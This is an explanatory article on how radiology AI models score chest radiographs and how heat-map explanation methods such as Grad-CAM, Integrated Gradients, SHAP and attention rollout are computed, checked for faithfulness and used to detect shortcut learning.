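# Explaining radiology AI to clinicians: heat maps, anatomical terms and the detection of shortcuts

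## How an imaging model reaches a diagnosis and what an explanation must show

Radiology AI is software that reads medical images, such as chest radiographs and CT scans, and estimates whether the patient has a given disease. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn from examples. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the diagnoses attached to a large set of past images. The resulting model can be accurate but hard to inspect, because no single weight corresponds to a finding that a radiologist would recognise. Developers therefore often supply an explanation with the output. This is usually a heat map, which colours the pixels of an image by their supposed importance to the output, though some systems name anatomical or clinical features instead. Physicians and auditors want such explanations largely because a model can give correct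 answers for reasons unrelated to disease and then fail at another hospital.

### From pixels to a score

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes an older model for chest radiographs whose basic design most classifiers still share. The software shrinks one frontal radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 brightness values, which the model takes as input. The model outputs 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of 14 findings, including pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The numbers need not add up to 1, since one patient may have several findings at once.

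A convolutional neural network computes the output from the input. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, describe this type of network as the most widely used in radiology. It slides small filters over the image, each a grid of weights, say three by three. At each position the network multiplies each of the nine pixels under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds the products. One filter gives a large value at a vertical edge, another at a certain texture. Each layer of filters takes the previous layer's outputs as its input, and later layers respond to larger and more complicated shapes. CheXNet has 121 layers, which reduce the image to a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds many values, called learned features, and each value measures how strongly some pattern that no one named in advance occurs in that part of the chest. The network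 averages each feature over the grid, multiplies the averages by a set of weights for pneumonia, and adds the results. Finally, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the sum z to a score between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 1.1 becomes a score of 0.75, and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for an image of this size, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer it computes how much weight each patch should give to every other patch, and mixes their lists in those proportions. A patch at the base of the left lung can therefore affect the values for one at the top of the right lung from the first layer on. Developers can draw these attention weights as a heat map, called an attention map. Convolution favours nearby parts of the image, which Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026),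 in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, consider a weakness when a diagnosis depends on distant parts of the body. Transformers need more training images and more computing power, which according to Hartsock and colleagues has kept most of them out of clinical work so far. Like a convolutional network, a transformer ends by computing a weighted sum and a score for each finding.

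To turn a model's score into a diagnosis, someone has to choose a threshold above which the software reports the finding. *Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification via Deep Learning* (2022) used 0.50. The choice sets the balance between sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other (*Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, 2013). In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) set their thresholds to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. Their network trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then cleared only about 25% of the NIH patients without pneumonia. A heat map can at best explain the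 score, and it doesn't show whether the threshold was sensible.

Researchers use the AUC to compare models without fixing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. *A tutorial on evaluating time-varying discrimination accuracy for survival models* (2017) gives a more useful interpretation: the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. At 0.5 the model does no better than chance, and at 1 it ranks every patient with the disease above every patient without it. The NIH network had an AUC of 0.750, so if we paired a random patient with the disease and a random patient without it, the network would rank them correctly three times in four.

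Training labels deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained on a public collection of 112,120 radiographs whose labels came from software that searched the radiologists' written reports. For images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand, trained a text classifier on 283 of them and tested it on the other 122. It correctly identified 34 of the 41 reports that were positive for pneumonia and 74 of the 81 that were not, and they then used it to label the whole collection. The classifier also counted a report as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. This is probably one reason, along with sicker patients, why 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled positive, against 1.2% at NIH. A model trained on such labels predicts whether a report would mention pneumonia, which is close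 to predicting whether the patient has it but not the same. Physicians also diagnose pneumonia from symptoms as well as from the image.

### What a radiologist reports

A radiologist's report gives a referring physician more than the score of 0.75 does. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, a report should describe findings in anatomical, pathological and radiological terms, compare them with earlier examinations, answer the clinical question, and give an impression with a specific diagnosis where possible and a differential diagnosis (other diseases that could explain the picture) where appropriate. Guidelines in other countries are similar. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* compared six sets of guidelines and found that five recommend both the comparison and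 the differential. Findings also include what is absent, since *Radiology reporting in rectal cancer using magnetic resonance imaging* defines them as pertinent observations, positive or negative.

For example, a radiologist might write "dense shadowing in the right lower lobe, about four centimetres across, new since the film of three days ago; no effusion; pneumonia more likely than a collapsed segment of lung." A colleague can check each part against the image and dispute it. The model's score contains none of these parts except, roughly, the name of the disease.

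The illustrations in *CheXNet*, captioned by a practising radiologist, show the gap between the model's output and a radiologist's description. For one patient, the model gives a high probability of "mass" and a heat map. The caption describes a cancer that began in the lung and has formed two large masses, one low in the left lung and one at the top of the right lung beside the mediastinum, the central part of the chest. The heat map's coloured patches convey a rough location, but the output omits the extent of the disease, its change over time and alternative diagnoses. Some of these omissions were unavoidable because the model received no earlier film, side view or patient history. During training, the developers also flipped images left to right at random and kept the same label, so the side of the disease made no difference to the correct answer. Newer vision-language models, which combine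 an image network with a text generator, draft reports in sentences, but even a well-written sentence does not show what in the image produced it.

### Checking one prediction, auditing a model

A radiologist at the workstation has one patient's image, the model's score and perhaps a minute to decide whether to believe that score. An auditor, who works before a hospital buys the model or while the hospital is using it, is less concerned with any single patient than with what the model relies on across thousands of images. The auditor usually has the reference diagnoses and can alter the images and run the model again.

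Borra and colleagues expect explanations to help physicians check a prediction against established knowledge and notice when a model relies on an artefact. *Clinical deployment environments* is more guarded. It recommends explanation methods for troubleshooting by developers, risk management by service providers and checks by auditors, but acknowledges the critics' point that these methods cannot yet establish whether a particular recommendation is correct. The critics have a strong case, because a model can rely on the right patch of lung and still misclassify it. Even a perfect account of how the model produced the score of 0.75 would therefore not show that the patient has pneumonia.

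### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of an explanation that people easily confuse. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to an expert, whether or not it is faithful. The paper is about language software, but the same distinction applies to explanations for either imaging task.

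Suppose a portable scanner prints the word PORTABLE in the corner of every film, and a model has come to rely on that word. One film from this scanner shows pneumonia in the right lower lobe, and the model gives it a pneumonia score of 0.9. If someone covers the lobe with a grey patch, the score stays at 0.9, but if they cover the word instead, it drops to 0.2. A heat map that colours the corner is therefore faithful to the model, although it looks absurd. A heat map that colours the right lower lobe would satisfy any radiologist but misrepresent the model. Because the patient does have pneumonia, the diagnosis would also seem to confirm this plausible map, and radiologists would trust the model more without good reason.

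Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement measures only the plausibility of an explanation, a point that many evaluations of heat maps overlook. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argued that better user performance does not prove that an explanation matches the model. In their invented example, software highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

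They also doubted that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a large network, since every explanation simplifies and so must be wrong on some inputs. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and given inputs. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

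### A shortcut in numbers

The word in the corner is a shortcut, a feature the model relies on that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is an association in the data, from a shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that association. A hospital's images may contain many spurious correlations even if a given model uses none of them.

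A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 chest radiographs. Pneumonia appears on 60% of those from its portable scanner and 10% of those from its fixed scanner, because staff bring the portable scanner to patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Fixed scanner | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

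A model could learn only the rule "portable means pneumonia" and use nothing about the lungs. It would flag 240 of the 300 patients with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 80%, and clear 540 of the 700 without, a specificity of 77%. The AUC is calculated from random pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. In 62% of pairs, only the patient with pneumonia was imaged on a portable scanner, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 34%, both were imaged on the same kind of scanner, and the tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.79. CheXNet's AUC for pneumonia was 0.768 on other data, so 0.79 would not look suspicious.

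Training rewards a model for matching the labels, whether it uses features of the lungs or of the scanner. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to rely on a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the relevant feature or when the relevant feature is noisier. Both are likely here, because pneumonia is often a vague shadow that resembles other conditions, while a printed word is the same every time.

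Although bedside patients at this hospital do have more pneumonia, the scanner rule tells the physician nothing new, because the physician already knows where the patient was scanned. The rule flags all 400 portable images, 160 of them wrongly, and misses all 60 patients with pneumonia on the fixed scanner. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 65 papers and found researchers objecting to such correlations on four grounds: the feature is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise, a human would not use it, or it does harm. The scanner rule can be criticised as irrelevant and harmful even if it is only ever used at this hospital, while whether it generalises depends on the next hospital to use it.

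The usual safeguard is a test set, a random share of the images that developers keep out of training. If they set aside 200 of the 1,000, on average 80 will be portable images, 48 of them with pneumonia, and 120 will be fixed ones, 12 with pneumonia. Sensitivity is again 80%, specificity 77% and the AUC 0.79. The test set has the same spurious correlation as the training images, and a model that recognised pneumonia from the lungs with the same error rates would get identical figures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the effect with drawings of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new drawings with that layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape.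 In the invented hospital, an auditor could expose the rule by computing the AUC separately for each scanner, which gives exactly 0.5 for both. But the auditor would already have to suspect the scanner and have a record of which image came from which.

Suppose the model is used at a second hospital, where 30% of the patients on each scanner have pneumonia. Of 1,000 patients there, again with 400 on the portable scanner, the rule flags 120 of the 300 with pneumonia and clears 420 of the 700 without it. Its sensitivity is 40%, its specificity 60% and its AUC 0.5. This is an external test, meaning a test on images from a hospital that supplied no training data. It is a much better check than an internal test, and Zech and colleagues found lower performance outside the training hospitals in three of their five comparisons. But an external test can still miss a shortcut. If the second hospital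 also keeps its portable scanner for the sickest patients, the rule keeps its AUC of 0.79. External collections may also be too small to give a clear answer. The Indiana collection that Zech and colleagues used had only 39 cases of pneumonia among 3,807 images, and their best model's AUC of 0.815 there had a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. When performance falls, the cause may be a different labelling practice or a different mix of patients, so the auditor still has to find out which feature of the images the model was using.

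## How heat maps and attention maps are computed

To find out which features of an image a model used, auditors often start with a heat map. Every method for making one assigns each pixel or region a number, called an attribution, that represents its share in the model's output. Some methods measure how the output changes when brightness is altered slightly or part of the image is removed, while others only record how a transformer mixes its image patches. Two heat maps of the same radiograph can therefore disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

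### Small changes in brightness

The simplest heat map shows the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for a greyscale image as

M_i = |∂S/∂x_i|

where x_i is the brightness of pixel i and S is the model's weighted sum for the chosen finding, before its conversion to a score between 0 and 1. The software runs the radiograph through the network to get S. It then works backwards through the layers, using the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, to find how fast S changes with each pixel. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises S by 0.02, the gradient there is 2. One backward pass gives the values for all 50,000 pixels.

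A bright spot on this map means that a slight change there would alter S more than the same change elsewhere, but removing the shadow there might not lower the score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem as saturation, in which a feature has a strong effect overall but almost none locally. If a large effusion has already pushed the sum as high as it will go, making the effusion slightly denser has almost no effect, so the gradient over it is close to zero.

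Gradient maps also tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Perhaps the scattered pixels really matter to the model. Smilkov and colleagues thought it more likely that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that no human could tell apart. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this n times and averages the results:

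M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

On their photographs, noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the brightness range gave the best maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. These settings may not suit radiographs, where a faint shadow can differ from the surrounding lung by less than 10%. The researchers judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with. They therefore have evidence that SmoothGrad makes maps more plausible, but not that it makes them more faithful.

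Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with saturation by comparing the image with a baseline, often a completely black image. The method changes the baseline into the real image in small steps along a straight line and accumulates the gradients on the way. For a model output f, an image x and a baseline b, the attribution of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt

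Software replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5%.

In a toy model with a single pixel, the output is twice the brightness up to a brightness of 0.5 and stays at 1 after that. For a pixel of brightness 0.8, the input gradient is 0. On the path from black, the gradient is 2 for the first 62.5% of the way and 0 for the rest, an average of 1.25. Multiplying this average by the distance of 0.8 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the output for the pixel (1) minus the output for black (0). *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains that, in general, the attributions of all pixels add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. If a radiograph scores 0.75 and the black image 0.05, the pixels' attributions add up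 to 0.70.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. In the toy example, a mid-grey baseline of 0.5 gives the pixel an attribution of 0, because the output doesn't change between 0.5 and 0.8. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into accumulated gradients and the distance from the baseline, which is zero for a pixel that matches the baseline. On a chest radiograph, a pneumothorax appears as a dark area without lung markings, because air is dark. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients would therefore assign little to that area, however much the model relied on it. *IG2* (2024) reports no consensus on the best baseline, so anyone who shows such a map should state which one they used.

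### Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping, or CAM, works with the learned features near the end of a convolutional network instead of with pixels. It needs a network that averages each feature over the grid and then computes a weighted sum, as CheXNet does. The map is the same weighted sum without the averaging, so it has one value per cell. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to other convolutional networks by calculating the weights from gradients. Call the grid of values for feature k the feature map A_k. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of S with respect to every cell of A_k and averages over the Z cells:

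α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂A_k(cell)

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σ α_k A_k)

As a worked example, suppose a network has two feature maps, each a grid of 2 by 2 cells. The first map, [[4, 0], [1, 0]], responds to hazy shadowing and has an averaged gradient of 0.5. The second, [[0, 2], [0, 3]], responds to crisp, normal-looking lung markings and has an averaged gradient of −0.25, so it lowers the pneumonia score.

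| Cell | First map × 0.5 | Second map × −0.25 | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower right | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |

The weighted sum is [[2, −0.5], [0.5, −0.75]], and the final step replaces the negative values with zero, giving [[2, 0], [0.5, 0]]. The heat map therefore colours the left side and leaves the right side blank, although both cells on the right counted against pneumonia. In a network of CheXNet's design, the four values add up to S, apart from a constant. Here they add up to 1.25, which the sigmoid function converts to a score of 0.78. The two coloured cells alone add up to 2.5, which would give a score of 0.92. The discarded values cancelled half of the evidence for pneumonia, but a radiologist can't tell from the map that there was any evidence against it.

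Selvaraju and colleagues used a ReLU to discard negative values because in photographs these probably belong to other objects. Without it, a map for "cat" sometimes covered more than the cat. This argument is reasonable for locating an object but weaker for a diagnosis, which depends on findings for and against. They also described a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to show the regions that count against the class. In the example it gives [[0, 0.5], [0, 0.75]], and software could display both maps side by side.

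Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. If a radiograph covers 35 by 35 cm and the last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, each cell is 5 cm across. A round nodule 1 cm wide fills about 3% of such a cell. The network that Selvaraju and colleagues used has a 14 by 14 grid, whose cells would still be 2.5 cm across. The value in a cell can also depend on pixels well outside it, because every layer of filters combines neighbouring cells from the previous layer.

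None of this is visible in the finished picture. Software enlarges the 49 values to the size of the radiograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with intermediate values. If one cell has a value of 2 and its neighbour 0.5, the picture fades from one to the other through 1.25 at the halfway point, although the network never computed a value there. The result looks like a soft-edged lesion with a definite centre. Displaying the 49 squares would look worse but would show more accurately what the network computed.

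To sharpen the enlarged map, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by a pixel-level gradient map from guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) warn in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that guided backpropagation has severe defects. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on CAM and the methods derived from it, most of which change how the weights are calculated or where the feature maps come from. LayerCAM uses a separate positive gradient for each cell instead of one average, so it can draw finer detail from earlier layers. Ablation-CAM removes one feature map at a time and measures the change in the score.

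### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion is the easiest method to understand, because a person could carry it out by hand. Software covers part of the radiograph with a grey patch, runs the model again and records how far the score drops:

attribution of a region = f(x) − f(x with the region covered)

Occlusion covers a patch of the image, runs the model, then moves the patch and repeats. With a patch of 32 by 32 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time, an image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 625 runs, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The advantage of occlusion is that it measures an actual change in the output. The two methods can produce quite different maps. Across 2,510 photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.254 between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps, though the older methods they tried correlated even less with occlusion.

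Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues list several weaknesses of occlusion. A small patch may cover too little of a pattern to change the score, while a large one gives only a rough location. A grey square in the middle of a lung is also unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because of the square itself rather than what it covers. Finally, occlusion can miss evidence that occurs in two places. Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, and the model's score is 0.9 when at least one lung is visible but 0.1 when both are covered. Covering either lung alone leaves the score at 0.9, so each lung gets an attribution of 0.

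LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) address this by hiding several regions at once. Both first divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. LIME creates many copies of the image with random superpixels greyed out and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple linear formula,

g = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + …

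where m_i is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The coefficients b_i are the attributions, and LIME usually displays only the largest few. They describe the simple formula, which may match the model poorly.

SHAP takes its attributions from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It considers every set T of visible regions that leaves out region i, measures how much the score rises when region i is added, and takes a weighted average over the sets:

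φ_i = Σ [|T|! (N − |T| − 1)! / N!] × [f(T and i) − f(T)]

N is the number of regions, and |T| is the number in the set T. For the patient with two affected lungs, uncovering the left lung raises the score by 0.8 if the right is covered and by 0 if it is visible. The average is 0.4, and the right lung gets the same, so together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. LIME would give each lung at most 0.4, and less if it gave more weight to nearly complete images. With 50 superpixels there are about a million billion combinations, so SHAP software has to estimate the average from a sample.

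### Attention and relevance in transformers

A transformer produces numbers that look like a ready-made heat map. In each layer, the network computes two short lists of numbers for every patch, a query and a key. It multiplies the query of one patch with the keys of all patches, divides by a constant, and applies a function called softmax, which converts the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the attention weights, the proportions in which the network mixes the patches:

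A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where Q and K hold the queries and keys and d is the length of each list. Many vision transformers also have a classification token, an extra list of numbers that belongs to no part of the image and from which the network computes the final score. An attention map usually shows the weights that this token gives to the 196 patches, arranged in a grid of 14 by 14.

A transformer produces many attention maps for each image, because each layer contains several attention heads that compute their own queries and keys in parallel. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examines a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, which produces 144 maps for every radiograph, so showing a single map requires choosing one or combining them.

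An attention weight also doesn't measure a patch's effect on the output. The network multiplies each weight by a third list, the value, which holds the information that the patch passes on. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value of −2 contributes −0.2, more than three times as much and in the opposite direction. Later layers may amplify or discard the contribution. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found a head that put 34.6% of its attention on one patch of printed text in the corner of a chest radiograph, 68 times an equal share. When they switched off the corresponding head in a diagnostic model, 10 of 200 predictions changed. The changes were no more common among images where the original head had concentrated on the corner (4.9%) than among the others (5.2%).

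Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information about the text, but their results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the diagnosis hardly depended on the text. They also found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs and switched it off in separately trained chest models, without showing that it did the same job there. Under either explanation, the bright patch on the attention map did not show how much the text mattered to the diagnosis.

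Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, pointed out a further difficulty. After the first layer, the list for each patch already contains information from other patches, so a high weight on the patch at the lung base in layer 10 says little about the lung base itself. Their method, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the image. It averages the heads in each layer and allows for the skip connection, through which every patch also keeps its previous list:

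Â = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents each patch passing on only its own information. Rollout multiplies these matrices across all layers. For example, if the classification token gives patch P a weight of 0.6 in the second layer, and P gives patch Q a weight of 0.8 in the first, the halved weights are 0.3 and 0.4. This path adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the attribution of Q, and rollout sums all such paths. In a small language model, rollout correlated better with the effect of deleting words (0.71) than the last layer's raw attention did (0.29).

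Rollout still ignores the values and most other calculations in the network, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as an approximation of how information moves through the model. The calculation also does not take the class into account, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes. This is a particular drawback in radiology, because a transformer that scores 14 findings on a radiograph has the same rollout map for all of them, including pneumonia, effusion and fracture.

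Relevance propagation starts from the score of one finding and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each input contributed. If a unit received 3 from one input and 1 from another, three quarters of its share of the score goes to the first. In the method's basic form, the shares at every layer add up to the original score, so the method divides up the score instead of measuring how sensitive it is to changes in the input. The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and variants of the method handle this differently.

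Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, adapted relevance propagation to transformers. For each layer they multiply the relevance R of every attention weight by its gradient ∇A for the chosen class, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

Ā = I + average of (∇A × R)⁺

One method multiplies gradient-weighted attention matrices across the layers, as in rollout, and uses the row for the classification token as the map. The gradient makes the map specific to one finding, but the method, like Grad-CAM, drops evidence against that finding.

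### Methods in recent radiology work

Grad-CAM remains common, including for transformers. Eshghi and colleagues left out papers that use it only for an illustration, because there are so many. Muhumuza and Kalenzi name Grad-CAM, attention rollout and LIME as the existing tools, and cite a 2025 study by Vanitha and colleagues that combined a vision transformer with Grad-CAM to detect tuberculosis on chest radiographs. A transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so developers must choose a substitute. Chefer and colleagues got the best results from the classification token's attention in the last layer. Two papers that both report "Grad-CAM" for a transformer may therefore have calculated different things. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also cite a 2025 comparison by Barekatain and colleagues, in which explanation methods for medical transformers disagreed substantially. Muhumuza and Kalenzi's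 own approach goes beyond drawing a map, because it also examines individual heads and switches them off. Relevance propagation is also in use. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) group relevance maps from many images to look for shortcuts, though mostly outside radiology.

Vision-language models widen the choice of what a heat map can explain. A CLIP-type model measures how well an image matches a sentence, and a heat map can show which regions support the match. Eshghi and colleagues caution that such maps depend on the wording. "Pneumonia" and "shadowing in the right lower lobe" may produce different maps for the same radiograph and model. For models that write text, Selvaraju and colleagues showed how to apply Grad-CAM to the probability of a caption, and the same calculation works for a single word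 of a report. Some newer methods refine the map with SAM, a general model for outlining objects, so a crisp outline around the heart may come from SAM rather than the diagnostic model.

### Choices that alter the picture

Even with a fixed method, whoever produces the map makes choices that can change what a radiologist sees, such as which layer to use. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM because its features correspond best to whole objects and still keep their location in the image. Earlier layers give a finer grid, which is appealing for small nodules, but their maps distinguish less well between classes.

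Methods that hide regions of an image must fill them with something, and choosing the fill is much like choosing a baseline. Grey is simple and easy to reproduce, but when Muhumuza and Kalenzi covered the printed text with a uniform grey patch, the head's attention to the corner rose, apparently because the patch stood out. Filling the area with texture from its surroundings lowered attention to the corner in 158 of 200 images. Realistic filling is therefore better for radiographs, provided it does not resemble disease.

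The colour scale strongly affects the impression a map makes. Software commonly stretches the colours so that the highest value in each image appears red. This makes faint patterns visible, but a map for a pneumonia score of 0.05 can then look as alarming as one for 0.95. A fixed scale for all patients avoids this but leaves some maps nearly blank. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme pixels could leave the rest of a gradient map almost black, so they capped values at the 99th percentile. They also preferred absolute values for photographs, where an object may be lighter or darker than its background. On radiographs, brightness has a physical meaning because denser tissue appears whiter. This is a good reason to keep the sign and show positive and negative values in different colours.

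Many displays hide all values below a threshold so that the anatomy stays visible. Selvaraju and colleagues set the threshold at 15% of the maximum to draw boxes around objects, and Chefer and colleagues set it at the mean. In the worked Grad-CAM example, 15% of the maximum is 0.3, which keeps both coloured cells, while the mean is 0.625, which hides the lower left cell. Simonyan and colleagues used the top 5% of pixels to start outlining an object. Marking a fixed percentage of pixels keeps the marked area the same size in every image, which helps with comparisons, but a 5% cutoff marks 61 square centimetres of a 35 by 35 cm radiograph even when no particular area influenced the score.

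Finally, someone has to choose which finding the map explains. The highest-scoring finding is the obvious default, but a radiologist who suspects something else may prefer a map for that finding. Eshghi and colleagues describe a method, Finer-CAM, that shows why one class scored higher than a similar one, which is closer to a differential diagnosis. Software will draw a map for any finding, even one with a score near zero. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that their network was more than 99.99% certain it showed an airliner, yet Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still marked them correctly. The researchers counted this as a sign of robustness, but a radiologist who saw such a map without the score could easily take it as support for a diagnosis that the model had scored as very unlikely.

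## Checking a heat map against the model and against expert outlines

Heat maps (many papers call them saliency maps) need testing before anyone relies on them, because software will draw a convincing map even for a finding to which the model gives a very low probability. Researchers test them in two ways. Some change the model or the image and check whether the map changes as it should, which helps show whether the map is faithful. Others compare the map with outlines that radiologists drew around the disease, which mainly measures whether the map is plausible. A method can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

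### Randomising the weights

The simplest way to check a heat map against the model is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and generate the map again. This removes what the network learned about pneumonia, so a map that reflects that learning should look quite different. If the map hardly changes, it must come mostly from the radiograph itself, for example from the edges of the ribs and the heart. According to *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that many popular methods were insensitive to this change and to training the network on shuffled labels.

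Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the test to chest radiographs. They trained networks on two public collections, one with outlines of pneumothorax and one with boxes around pneumonia. They then tested eight methods, including input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions of the image. They randomised one network layer by layer, starting at the output end, and compared each new map with the original using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with no common structure. A method passed if full randomisation brought the average similarity below that of maps for two different patients. This threshold is sensible because erasing everything the network learned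 should change the map at least as much as swapping the patient does.

Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both collections, and XRAI failed on both. These results don't carry over to other models. In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on software for bone and joint images. Input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and XRAI passed the sensitivity test there, although all four had failed on pneumothorax. As in Arun's study, no method met every criterion.

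Passing this test proves only that the map depends on the weights in some way. Guided backpropagation passed, despite the severe defects that Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn about. The test is also easier to pass for methods that produce much the same map for every patient. A method whose maps for two patients typically have a similarity of 0.7 passes with a score of 0.65 after randomisation, while one with a typical similarity of 0.3 fails with a score of 0.35. A failure is more informative, since a map that looks the same with and without training cannot show what the network learned in training.

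### Deleting and inserting the marked pixels

Deletion tests a map more directly. Software removes pixels in steps, starting with those that have the highest attribution, and runs the model after each step. If the map is faithful, the model's score should fall quickly. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the score should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

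The model scores the portable film with pneumonia in the right lower lobe at 0.9 because of the printed word. If software deletes 5% of the pixels at a time in the order set by the map that colours the word, the scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, an average of 0.375. If it uses the map that colours the lobe, the score stays at 0.9. The deletion test, which needs no radiologist, therefore rates the map of the word as better because it is faithful to the model, even though it is clinically absurd.

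The test has the same problems as occlusion with unnatural fills and duplicated evidence, so it can give a low score to a map that correctly marks pneumonia in both lungs. It is also biased towards maps made by occlusion, which measure nearly the same quantity.

For these reasons, a deletion or insertion score means little without a control, such as random pixels, that a map must beat to pass. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* used two insertion-type tests on brain MRI scans and chest radiographs, one based on the network's accuracy and one on its confidence. XRAI and ScoreCAM (a variant of CAM) did well on accuracy, but random masks sometimes beat established methods on confidence, possibly because randomly scattered pixels sample the whole image and so give the network more information than one compact patch does.

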